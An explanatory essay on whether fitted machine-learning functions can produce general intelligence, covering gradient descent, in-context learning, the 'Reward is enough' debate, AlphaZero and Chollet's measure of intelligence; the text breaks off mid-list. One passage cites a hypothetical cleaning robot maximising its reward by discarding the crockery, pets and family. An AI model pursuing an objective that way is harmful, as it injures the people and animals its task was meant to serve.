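# Can learning a fitted input-output function yield general intelligence?

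## Fitted functions and procedures that produce them

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from data. A programmer chooses the general form of a calculation, leaves some numbers in it open, and has a computer adjust them until the results match recorded examples or score well on some measure. The language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are made this way. Researchers disagree about whether this method can yield general intelligence, meaning roughly the ability to take up new tasks of many kinds without new engineering for each. Much of the disagreement concerns the difference between a function that performs a task and a procedure that can produce such functions for new tasks. Converting between two temperature scales illustrates the difference.

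### Fitting a function to data

An input-output function is a rule that assigns an output to every input it accepts. For example, the function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit assigns 59 degrees Fahrenheit to 15 degrees Celsius. Jovian's *The Basics*, a programming notebook for beginners, uses this conversion as a first exercise in machine learning. The computer is given sample Celsius temperatures (0, 8, 15, 22 and 38) with matching Fahrenheit values and has to find the rule from them, although a programmer could type in the formula, f(x) = 1.8x + 32.

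Suppose the programmer chooses a straight line, f(x) = wx + b. Training can change the parameters w and b, but not the form of the function. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its parameters are usually called weights, and a large network has hundreds of billions of them.

Training requires a measure of how badly the current function matches the data, called the loss. For a line, this is usually the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the outputs and the correct values. The traveller's rule of thumb "double it and add 30" corresponds to w = 2 and b = 30. Its errors on the five temperatures are −2, −0.4, 1, 2.4 and 5.6 degrees, so the loss is 8.46.

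One way to reduce the loss is to nudge a single parameter, run the model again and see whether the loss falls. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes this method and dismisses it because it requires two runs of the model for every weight. Gradient descent gets the same information for all the weights at once. It uses calculus to find the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss would rise if each parameter grew. Starting from the rule of thumb, the slopes are about 111 for w and 2.6 for b. Moving each parameter against its slope, by a thousandth of the slope's size, gives w = 1.889 and b = 29.997, and the loss drops to 1.61. (The parameter b has moved slightly the wrong way because w was causing most of the error; it climbs back later.) After ten thousand such steps, w is 1.800 and b is 31.999. A line is an easy case. Google's *Linear regression* course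 notes that its loss is convex, which means that the loss forms a bowl with no false bottoms where the descent could get stuck. The loss of a large neural network is not guaranteed to have this shape, but gradient descent works well there in practice.

A fitted function is a mapping from inputs to outputs whose parameters were adjusted in training until it matched data or scored well on an objective. A function fitted to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can do nothing else. If someone enters 10 to convert kilograms to pounds, it returns 50, when the right answer is about 22.

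### Generalisation

A low loss on the training data shows little by itself. *Deep Learning with Python* gives an example using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. If the labels are shuffled, so that a picture of a 4 may be labelled 7, even a fairly small network will still drive its training loss down. It does so by memorising which label goes with which image, and it does not improve at all on images outside the training set, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to what the images show.

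Developers want generalisation, which is good performance on inputs that were absent from training. They estimate it by holding back some of the data. They use validation data to guide design choices, such as the size of the network, and test data for a final check. The two have to be separate because every design choice a developer makes after seeing a score leaks a little information about the scored data into the model. After enough of these choices, the score is a less reliable guide to performance on new inputs than it seems.

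A function generalises inside the training distribution, the range and mix of cases from which the training data came, when it handles new cases of the same sort. Generalising outside it, to cases that differ in range or in kind, is harder, and a function can do the first well and the second badly. Suppose the five Fahrenheit readings came from a thermometer that shows only whole degrees: 32, 46, 59, 72 and 100. A fourth-degree polynomial has five parameters, enough to pass through all five points exactly, for a training loss of zero. At 30 degrees Celsius, which lies between training points, it gives 86.4 degrees Fahrenheit, where the correct figure is 86. At 100 degrees Celsius, far outside their range, it gives 291, where the correct figure is 212. The best straight line misses all five rounded readings by a fraction of a degree but gives 211.6 at 100 degrees Celsius. It does well there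 because the true relation happens to be a line, which the five pairs did not guarantee.

### A procedure that returns functions

For a straight line, gradient descent is more machinery than the job requires. The method of least squares, which the French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre was the first to publish and which Carl Friedrich Gauss had found before him, gives the best line directly. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the inputs and outputs. Then

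w = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², and b = ȳ − w·x̄.

For the five exact temperature pairs, the averages are 16.6 and 61.88 and the two sums are 1,510.56 and 839.2, so the formulas give w = 1.8 and b = 32.

Call this procedure B. Given any set of pairs D, B returns a function f_D. Temperature pairs yield the temperature conversion. Pairs of kilograms and pounds yield a different function, and a list of taxi journeys with their fares yields a third, made up of a fixed charge and a price per kilometre. The same B handles all three tasks, so it has a kind of generality that the temperature formula lacks.

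B is narrow because every function it returns is a straight line, whatever the data. A stone dropped from a height has fallen 0, 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 metres after 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. From these pairs B returns f(t) = 14.7t − 4.9, which puts the stone 4.9 metres above the hand at the moment of release. A statistician can recover the correct rule, 4.9t², by adding a squared term, but that means redesigning B.

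The example separates three questions that are easy to run together.

- How good is f at its task?
- Over how wide a range of tasks does B return a good f?
- Who, or what, built B?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the other two. The temperature formula is perfect, but that is no evidence that the procedure that produced it could also fit the motion of a falling stone. We also can't tell from the formula where the procedure came from, or even whether a learning procedure was involved, since an engineer might have typed the formula in.

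A general learning mechanism is a procedure that, given data or experience from a new task, produces a function that performs the task, and does so across a wide range of tasks without people redesigning the procedure. Least squares works on too narrow a range of tasks to qualify. Gradient descent applied to neural networks has a much wider range, since nearly the same training loop produces image classifiers, translators and game players. But people still choose the loss and the form of the network and gather the data for each new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, describes the need to gather data as a major limitation of the usual practice, in which each new language task required further training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples.

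### Procedures that are themselves fitted

B is also a function. It takes a dataset and returns a function, so B can, at least in principle, be fitted as well.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, put the idea in a form that a neural network can handle. Instead of returning a whole function, the network takes a dataset D together with one new input x′ and returns a prediction y′ for that input:

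({(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)}, x′) ↦ y′

Many mappings have this form but learn nothing, such as one that returns 32 whatever D contains. Kirsch and colleagues reserve the term "learning algorithm" for mappings whose predictions improve as D grows, and call a learning algorithm general-purpose if it learns on a wide range of tasks. Least squares is a learning algorithm by this definition, since more pairs tend to bring the line closer to the truth when the readings are noisy, but it isn't general-purpose.

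Meta-learning is training on many tasks so that a system becomes better at learning further tasks. To apply it to the temperature example, a researcher would invent thousands of scales, each with its own w and b, and turn each into a short sequence of pairs. The network receives some pairs from one scale and a new reading, and must predict the matching value. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the scales. No single conversion formula will do well across all of them, so a network that does well on new scales must in some way be using the pairs it receives. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) describes this setup as reducing meta-learning to ordinary supervised training on sequences, and networks trained along these lines do carry out linear regression. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) traces the goal of meta-learning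 back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1987.

There are now two learning procedures, one inside the other. The outer one is gradient descent, which people wrote and which changes the weights. The inner one is whatever the trained network does with the pairs in its input, and no person wrote it. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of research on language and neural networks, stresses that the inner procedure can differ from the outer one, including in how it updates and in its built-in preferences among possible answers. The review also notes that whether a task counts as new depends on which procedure is meant. A freshly invented temperature scale is a new task for the inner procedure, which has to work out w and b from a handful of pairs, but for the outer procedure it is one more case from a familiar family.

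### Language models and their frozen weights

A language model is a much larger fitted function. It takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every possible next token. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. It starts with random weights, receives passages from the training data and assigns probabilities to each next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents each stage of its training. The team pretrained its largest model, with about 375 billion weights, on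 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected text with the same prediction objective.

Developers then train the model further by reward, scoring what it does instead of giving it a correct next token. K2-Horizon's largest model acted in settings such as a search engine, an isolated computer or a conversation with a simulated user. A checking program scored the outcome, and training shifted the weights towards behaviour that succeeded. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes rewards with a definite criterion, such as whether code passes its tests, from preference tuning, where the standard is itself learned. Most developers also train on worked demonstrations of the desired behaviour. All of this is still fitting, with a different objective.

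After training, the weights normally stay fixed. A user's question changes the model's input but not the function, much as entering a new temperature in the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula doesn't change 1.8 or 32. *Deep Learning with Python* treats this as a basic limit on what such models can do, and it seems to rule out learning after training.

In-context learning complicates the matter. A model learns in context when it improves at a task by using examples or notes in its input, with its weights unchanged. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 worked examples of a task, followed by an unfinished case for it to complete. Someone could do the same with an invented temperature scale, typing that 0 becomes 7, 10 becomes 37 and 20 becomes 67, then asking what 5 becomes. If the model answers 22, it has applied the rule 3x + 7 without changing its weights, using the three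 pairs as D.

It is harder to say what has happened inside the model in such a case. It may have worked out a slope and an intercept, as least squares would. Or it may have matched the puzzle to the many arithmetic exercises in its training text and applied a routine it had already learned. With real Celsius and Fahrenheit pairs it would need even less, since the formula is common on the internet and the pairs only have to show which formula the user wants. Kirsch and colleagues use the term "task identification" for cases where the examples only indicate which task known from training to perform, and they distinguish it from general-purpose learning. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that cover both possibilities.

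A frozen language model is an f. Whether fitting an input-output function can yield general intelligence depends on whether that f also contains a B, and on how wide a range of tasks the B covers before people have to supply new data, new rewards or a new design. Critics such as Chollet and Darwiche doubt that success on particular tasks is evidence of such a B. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017) likens training neural networks to students fitting curves to laboratory measurements. Proponents of larger models and more varied data expect the fitting itself to produce the B.

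## The argument that optimising one task shows no general mechanism

Doubts about what success on a task shows are older than language models. In 2021 they were central to a dispute over reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Four researchers at the AI company DeepMind proposed that pursuing reward could account for intelligence in general. Herbert Roitblat, author of the book *Algorithms Are Not Enough*, replied that their examples did not support the claim.

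### The reward-is-enough hypothesis

Reinforcement learning splits a problem into an agent and an environment. The agent receives observations and chooses actions. Everything outside the agent's decision-making, including its body if it has one, is part of the environment. At each step the environment returns a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal, and the agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time.

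In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as an agent's means of maximising its reward. One of their examples is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger down. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, remember where it hid them and bluff rivals who might steal them. It needs no separate objective for perception or memory. Another example is an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects. To collect very many, it might have to learn about tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. The researchers therefore expect intelligence to arise under many different rewards, as long as the environment is rich enough.

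The hypothesis describes what a good reward maximiser would have to be able to do, but not how to build one. Silver and colleagues also conjecture that an agent that learns by trial and error to maximise reward in a complex environment will, in practice, develop general intelligence. They offer no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need, and they accept that someone could construct environments in which it fails to learn.

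Their main practical example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its reward was zero until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames in Go as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero became strong at all of them by training to win games.

Silver and colleagues do not make the same claim for fitting recorded data. They point out that a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They expect a system that only imitates people to stay largely within what people already do, which puts them closer to the critics of language models than to the people who scale them up.

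### Roitblat's reply

Roitblat's reply appeared in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*. He picks out three statements from the DeepMind paper: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and success is measured by reward. He argues that together they are circular, because they use reward maximisation both to define intelligence and to explain it. He compares this to a character in Molière who explains that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

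The charge is only partly fair. The hypothesis would be true by definition if "intelligence" meant only success at maximising reward, but Silver and colleagues also name abilities, such as language and social intelligence, that can be described without mentioning reward. Whether pursuing a simple reward requires those abilities is a factual question, and it does not always require them. Bacteria, for example, reproduce very successfully without language. Which abilities are needed depends on the environment and the body, and Roitblat makes a similar point when he objects that reward by itself explains little.

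Without its examples, the argument against reading generality into success runs as follows.

1. A trained system does very well on a task, as measured by some objective.
2. For any behaviour whatever, someone can name an objective on which it is optimal.
3. Even if people fixed the objective beforehand, the success may depend on other choices they made for that task, such as how to represent it and which actions to allow.
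4. So a narrow procedure could have produced the success, and so could a general one.
5. A general learning mechanism must produce good functions for a wide range of new tasks, without people redesigning it.
6. Therefore the success does not show that a general learning mechanism was at work.

Some critics conclude that fitting functions cannot yield a general learning mechanism. This much stronger claim needs premises that are not in this list.

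Roitblat finds precedents for the second and third premises in the history of psychology. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by past rewards. On his account, if a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", they must earlier have been rewarded for saying that word in response to some feature of the painting. Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that the person might equally have said "hideous" or suggested lunch, and that Skinner could only name the responsible feature afterwards. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a neural network to turn English verbs into the past tense. Two years later, Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever showed that the way the network coded the sounds of words already contained the information it needed to succeed. A reader disputes the first precedent in a comment under Roitblat's article, saying that at least half of psychology never accepted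 that Chomsky had demolished Skinner.

### An objective for any behaviour

The second premise has a short proof. A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent can be in. Take any policy and define a reward that pays for following it:

R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

Researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The discounted total, called the return, is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Since no single reward exceeds 1, no policy can have a return greater than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The policy π achieves exactly that return, so it is optimal even if it is foolish.

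Consider a street lamp with two states, day and night, which alternate whatever the lamp does. Its two actions are on and off. An electrician has wired it backwards, so that it burns by day and goes dark at night. The recipe above pays 1 for being on by day, 1 for being off at night, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9 and a start by day, the four possible policies earn these returns:

| Policy | Rewards | Return |
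|---|---|---|
| On by day, off at night | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Always on | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 5.26 |
| Always off | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 4.74 |
| Off by day, on at night | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |

By this standard, the faulty lamp is perfect and a working lamp is the worst possible. A reward of this kind is a post hoc objective, meaning one chosen after observing a behaviour so that the behaviour counts as optimal. It is easy to construct because it restates the policy in another notation. It also carries no information about where the policy came from, which here was a wiring mistake.

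Silver and colleagues concede the mathematical point that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour. They say they mean something much stronger, that abilities arise in the service of some ordinary goal without anyone rewarding them directly. AlphaZero's reward meets this standard. The researchers fixed it before training, and it takes one line to state, whereas a reward built like the lamp's would have to specify a move for every position on the board.

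The squirrel is a weaker example. Silver and colleagues started from its familiar habit of burying nuts and named a goal that fits it, rather than measuring what a squirrel's brain maximises and predicting the behaviour from that. Roitblat likens this to assuming that every trait exists because it solved some problem, a habit that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised in evolutionary biology. One of their examples was the theory that Aztec human sacrifice made up for a shortage of meat. The theory fits the fact that people ate parts of the victims, but it fits badly with the facts that other protein was available and that the people who ate the victims were privileged and already had enough food. This case shows that an objective named afterwards can still be tested against facts it was not chosen to fit.

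### Tasks that no reward captures

The proof covers one fixed policy, but a task often allows several policies or ranks them, and then a suitable reward may not exist. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards that depend only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on earlier history. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that an agent might pass through. For each kind, it proves that some tasks in some environments cannot be expressed by a Markov reward. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

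The lamp can illustrate one of their two-state examples. Suppose an inspector will accept any lamp that is on in exactly one of the two states, because reversed wiring is easy to fix. The working and reversed lamps should then share the highest return, and the always-on and always-off lamps should have lower returns. No Markov reward can achieve this, because the working and reversed lamps together use each combination of state and action once, and so do the always-on and always-off lamps. The two pairs must therefore have the same total return, as they do in the table, where 10 + 0 equals 5.26 + 4.74. If the working and reversed lamps both have the maximum return, the always-on and always-off lamps must have it too.

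A reward that depends on the past would solve the inspector's problem, because it could be 1 whenever the lamp's setting differs from the previous one. Abel and colleagues give a similar case on a grid, where the task is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Such cases are not rare. For each experimental setting, the team drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends this line of work to tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

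These theorems count against the older idea that a reward can express every goal. Silver and colleagues separate that idea from their own claim, which requires only that some rewards produce intelligence, so the theorems do not refute *Reward is enough*. They do qualify the premise that an objective is always available. Some reward always fits a single observed behaviour, so finding it is uninformative. Finding a reward that fits a whole set or ranking of behaviours does show something about the task, because there may be none, but it does not show how a system came to perform the task.

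### What people supplied to AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a better test of the third premise, since its reward was fixed in advance. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome. A tree search then explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. The program plays against itself, and the network learns to predict the moves the search preferred and the results of the games. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and later played a 100-game match against it without a loss. The researchers describe this as learning *tabula rasa*, with no knowledge of the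 games except their rules.

Roitblat replies that people built a good deal of knowledge into AlphaZero. They gave it the rules, a way of encoding the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching a tree of them, and they arranged for it to play against itself. The program did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns, and it could not try anything outside the listed moves, such as stacking the stones in a pile. Treating a game as a tree of moves was itself a major human invention. He sees no evidence that the same design could learn Monopoly.

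How much this matters depends on whether the claim is about the trained network or the procedure that trained it. The researchers trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. But they used the same procedure and settings for all three games, except for some random noise that they scaled to the usual number of legal moves. AlphaZero is therefore evidence that the procedure works across a small family of board games, which is more than one task but far from a wide range of tasks.

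Later work shortened the list of things that people supplied. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which plans without being given the rules. It fits one function that turns observations into an internal state, another that predicts the next internal state and reward after an imagined action, and a third that suggests moves and estimates their worth. MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set new records for average and median score on 57 Atari games. People still designed the tree search and the general form of the network, and the method did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. But MuZero replaced the supplied rules with a learned model, which suggests that the division between what people supply and what a system learns is not fixed.

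Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, applies the same accounting to language models. He lists 17 human contributions, including the training data, the number and type of layers, the training task, the feedback and the prompt. He lists only one machine contribution, adjusting parameters by gradient descent. He calls this imbalance "anthropogenic debt" and compares the model to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks across the finish line.

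Some contributions on the list count against generality more than others. People choose the layers, the training data and the training task once, and can then use the resulting model for many tasks. Needing people to make those choices doesn't make the model less general, just as a human infant's intelligence is no less general because the infant did not design its own brain. Contributions that people must make again for each new task are more damaging. Roitblat's best example is a study of medical diagnosis that compared doctors with a language model working alone. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the model's prompt, so its results partly reflected their own skill.

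Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, raises a related complaint about another of the DeepMind examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. The robot could maximise cleanliness by getting rid of the crockery, the pets and the family. To prevent this, people have to supply constraints, and they may need new ones when a pet or a toddler arrives. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a useful robot, but it is weaker evidence about generality, because a robot would need a wide range of abilities to carry out such a plan against resistance. The example shows that reward may fail to specify what people want, but such a reward could still produce a capable agent.

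### Whether selection can produce anything new

Roitblat's further argument points towards the stronger conclusion. He says that reward only selects among actions that already exist, making some more likely and others less, and that program designers have so far supplied those actions. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar like a bat. Evolution could perhaps give its descendants these abilities over millions of years, but only because mutation and recombination keep producing variants to select from.

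The obvious reply is that evolution is itself a selective process, and it produced general learners. The reader who defended Skinner also argues that survival and reproduction shaped the learning mechanisms animals inherit. Chollet, who disputes that scale is enough, gives a similar account in *Deep Learning with Python*. Early brains ran fixed programs that evolution had encoded in the genes. As animals met more varied and less predictable situations, no fixed set of programs could cover them, and selection began to favour brains that could produce suitable behaviour on the spot.

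Roitblat can answer that evolution had a rich source of variation and that reinforcement learning lacks one. Whether reinforcement learning lacks one depends on what counts as an option. AlphaZero's designers supplied the legal moves of Go but not the strategies, which are long combinations of those moves. A language model's supplied actions are tokens. Programs and proofs are sequences of tokens, so a fixed set of tokens places almost no limit on which ones the model could write. The practical limit is whether training ever reaches the useful sequences, because reward cannot reinforce a success that the system never produces. Whether reward training builds new abilities or mainly brings out ones the model already had is an empirical question.

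Evolution is therefore a counterexample to the claim that selection can never produce a general learner. It does not show that gradient descent on a neural network will produce one, because the two processes differ in what they vary, what they select and how long they run.

### Functions, models and stored programs

Darwiche and Chollet focus more on the fitted function itself than on reward. Darwiche contrasts function-based approaches to AI with model-based ones. A function-based system maps inputs directly to outputs, as when a network turns the pixels of a photograph into the word "dog". A model-based system represents knowledge about the world and reasons with it. He illustrates the difference with a balloon that lifts a lever when someone blows air into it. A function fitted to measurements can predict the lever's position from the amount of air, but it cannot predict what would happen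 if someone pinched the balloon, because that requires a model of the mechanism.

He also borrows an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who compares a traveller with a map to one who has only a list of turns. When a road is closed, the traveller with the map can work out another route. A longer list would help only with closures its maker had foreseen, and no list of limited size can cover every combination of closures.

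The argument is sound for a function that stores answers, but a route-finding program is also a function. It takes a map, a destination and a list of closed roads and returns a route, and a short program can handle closures that nobody anticipated. Learning procedures such as least squares are functions too, so a system that computes a function may still be able to learn. Darwiche himself says that a function can capture every behaviour, intelligent or not. He leaves open whether the function for a given ability is compact enough to represent and whether people can estimate it from the data they can gather.

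Darwiche pointed out in 2017 that AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, combined neural networks with search and other established techniques, so it did not rely on function fitting alone. He left open whether a strong Go player could be learned purely from data. MuZero complicates his contrast between functions and models, because it plans using a fitted function that predicts the consequences of actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that in Atari games the network played well even when it chose moves with no real search, perhaps because training had already captured some of the benefit of planning. A fitted function can therefore do some of what a model does, although people wrote the search that used it.

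In his 2025 textbook, Chollet describes a trained language model as a database of knowledge and small programs, all stored in one fitted curve. A prompt works like an address in the database. The model retrieves what is stored there and, because the curve is continuous, can also interpolate between neighbouring items. On this view, it cannot write a new program for a task that has no close counterpart in its training. His example is the old trick question of whether a kilo of steel is heavier than a kilo of feathers. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that *ten* kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers, giving the answer to the familiar question even though the numbers had changed.

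Chollet connects this to the way researchers set goals. If they fix a task in advance, they can buy skill at it with more data or more built-in knowledge, and they will take that shortcut because it is easier than building something general. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and taught researchers little about human intelligence. Chollet concludes that no path leads from a collection of task-specific skills to general intelligence. (His formal measure of intelligence accordingly rewards the efficient acquisition of new skills.)

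However, his claim that networks only retrieve stored programs does not by itself rule out learning. Suppose one of those programs is least squares, or something like it. Given three readings from an invented temperature scale, the network could retrieve that program, run it on the readings and so produce a new program, a conversion rule that appeared nowhere in its training. How much a network can learn this way depends on which programs training leaves in its weights, how reliable they are, and whether the network can combine them.

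Chollet answers those questions pessimistically, holding that the stored programs are brittle and that language models cannot combine them into new ones while working on a task. Experiments can test these claims about particular systems. He applies the claims to models that rely only on their weights and stored programs, and treats test-time adaptation differently because it lets a system search, reason or adjust its weights during a task. He credits o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in December 2024, with signs of genuine fluid intelligence, which he defines as the ability to handle problems one has not prepared for.

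### The modest and the strong conclusion

Success on one task does not show that a system has a general learning mechanism. Roitblat (2025) argues that a system with general intelligence will pass the test, but it does not follow that a system which passes has general intelligence. Drawing that inference is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. He compares it to trying to tell from an empty cookie jar who took the cookies.

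He applies the point to ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles that Chollet designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. A company could in principle generate every likely pattern, pay people to label the rule behind each one, and train a model on the labels. The model would then pass by repeating human reasoning. He is right to warn against treating a test score as proof, but a score can still be evidence. The more varied and harder to foresee the tasks are, the less likely it is that a model passed by repeating human answers. Success at one task known in advance, such as chess, provides almost no evidence of this kind.

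The strong conclusion is that fitting functions cannot yield a general learning mechanism. Roitblat comes close to it in 2021, writing that reinforcement learning cannot remove the dependence on people to structure problems. In 2025 he says that current and foreseeable generative models cannot achieve general intelligence, but that future inventions may make it possible. Darwiche says that one cannot rule out building very complex functions from data.

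One of Roitblat's arguments for the stronger view concerns problems that need an insight. An example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left after two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. Trying arrangements one by one takes a very long time. The problem becomes easy once someone notices that every domino covers one dark and one light square, while the missing corners had the same colour. The remaining dark and light squares are unequal in number, so no covering exists. Roitblat argues that gradual parameter adjustment cannot find such a solution, because no step brings the solver measurably closer until it finds the right way of seeing the problem.

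This argument confuses the process that builds a function with the process the function carries out. Gradient descent works in small steps, but a network it trained to perform least squares would compute the best-fitting line directly. Whether networks trained on existing text and rewards can find new insights is therefore an empirical question, and previously unsolved problems are a natural test.

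AlphaZero's success at Go does not establish a general mechanism, but the narrowness of its networks does not show that every fitted function is narrow. The replies to the strong conclusion show only that a general learner could be a fitted function and that a selective process, evolution, once produced one. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to do so, and the argument does not establish how much data or computation gradient descent would need.

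## What would distinguish a general mechanism from many fitted functions

A trained system that does well on a long list of tasks may have learned many fitted functions, each suited to a familiar kind of task, and a way of choosing among them and blending their answers. Or it may have a general learning mechanism, which can produce a new function when none of the stored ones will do. We would expect high scores on familiar tasks in either case. Both explanations can also be partly true, since a general mechanism would probably draw on stored functions and might cover some kinds of task better than others.

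### A table that answers every question

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that takes an hour-long Turing test using only stored conversations. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a large team of programmers lists them all and keeps those in which the second party's replies make sense. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with their exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. Block concludes that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers.

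No question can expose this machine, because its list covers everything the judge could type. A test of learning can't expose it either. If the judge invents a temperature scale, gives three readings and asks for a fourth, the programmers have already considered that conversation and worked out the answer. Making the test longer doesn't help, because a long enough list can pass any test with a fixed limit on its length.

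A table with 101 rows can list the Fahrenheit equivalent of every whole-number Celsius temperature from −50 to 50. An examiner who asks only for those values can't tell the table from the formula 1.8x + 32. Asking about 15.5 degrees would distinguish them, unless someone has added rows for the half degrees.

Block compares the machine to a chess player named Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. Jones seems to play brilliantly, but he is only repeating their moves. Block says that if engineers equip a machine to learn and solve problems, the intelligence it then shows is its own, even though people built it.

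The table's weak point is its size. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is enough to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies. But someone who wants to know how an actual machine works can rule out such a table, because it could not exist.

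*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) stresses that the table's demands grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates what this means in practice. English speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so a table with M bits of storage can cover a conversation of roughly

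t = log₂(M) / 16.7 seconds.

Language models can't work by storing every possible conversation, because they have far too little storage. A machine as big as the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, could converse this way for 37 seconds, or 27 seconds once Shieber allows for the time signals take to cross the machine. Doubling the storage adds only 0.06 seconds. By the same formula, the 375 billion weights of K2-Horizon's largest model, at 16 bits each, would cover about two and a half seconds.

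A system much smaller than the list of its correct answers has to work some of them out. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) uses this fact to distinguish memorising a domain from knowing it. By its definition, a system memorises a domain if its description grows with the number of answers it can give, and knows the domain if its description stays the same length as the number of answers grows without limit. A multiplication table needs 100 entries for numbers up to 10 and 10,000 for numbers up to 100, while the instructions for long multiplication stay the same length. But long multiplication is as narrow as the temperature formula. A short description shows that a system uses rules, but a system could contain thousands of separate rules without being able to make a new one.

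### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) tries to measure the ability to make new rules. He begins with a table that generalises a little: for a situation it has not stored, it returns the action for the nearest one it has. Given unlimited practice data, such a table could play any video game well, because some stored situation would always be close enough. Developers can therefore increase a system's skill just by adding data, without improving its ability to generalise.

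One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its release to the public, non-champion players had found strategies that beat it reliably.

Chollet separates a skill program, which performs one task, from the intelligent system that produces skill programs. The skill program corresponds to the temperature formula f, and the intelligent system corresponds to the fitting procedure B. He measures intelligence in four steps.

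1. The system produces a skill program, which responds to a practice situation.
2. The task returns feedback, and the system updates itself. These two steps repeat until practice ends.
3. The examiner freezes the last skill program and runs it on new situations. Its average score is its skill.
4. The examiner asks how much relevant information the system needed to reach a chosen level of skill.

The last step relies on algorithmic complexity. H(s) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs s, and H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t as input. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the chosen level of skill, and T the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. Chollet defines three quantities, each as a fraction of H(S).

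- **Priors** are what the system starts with: P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S).
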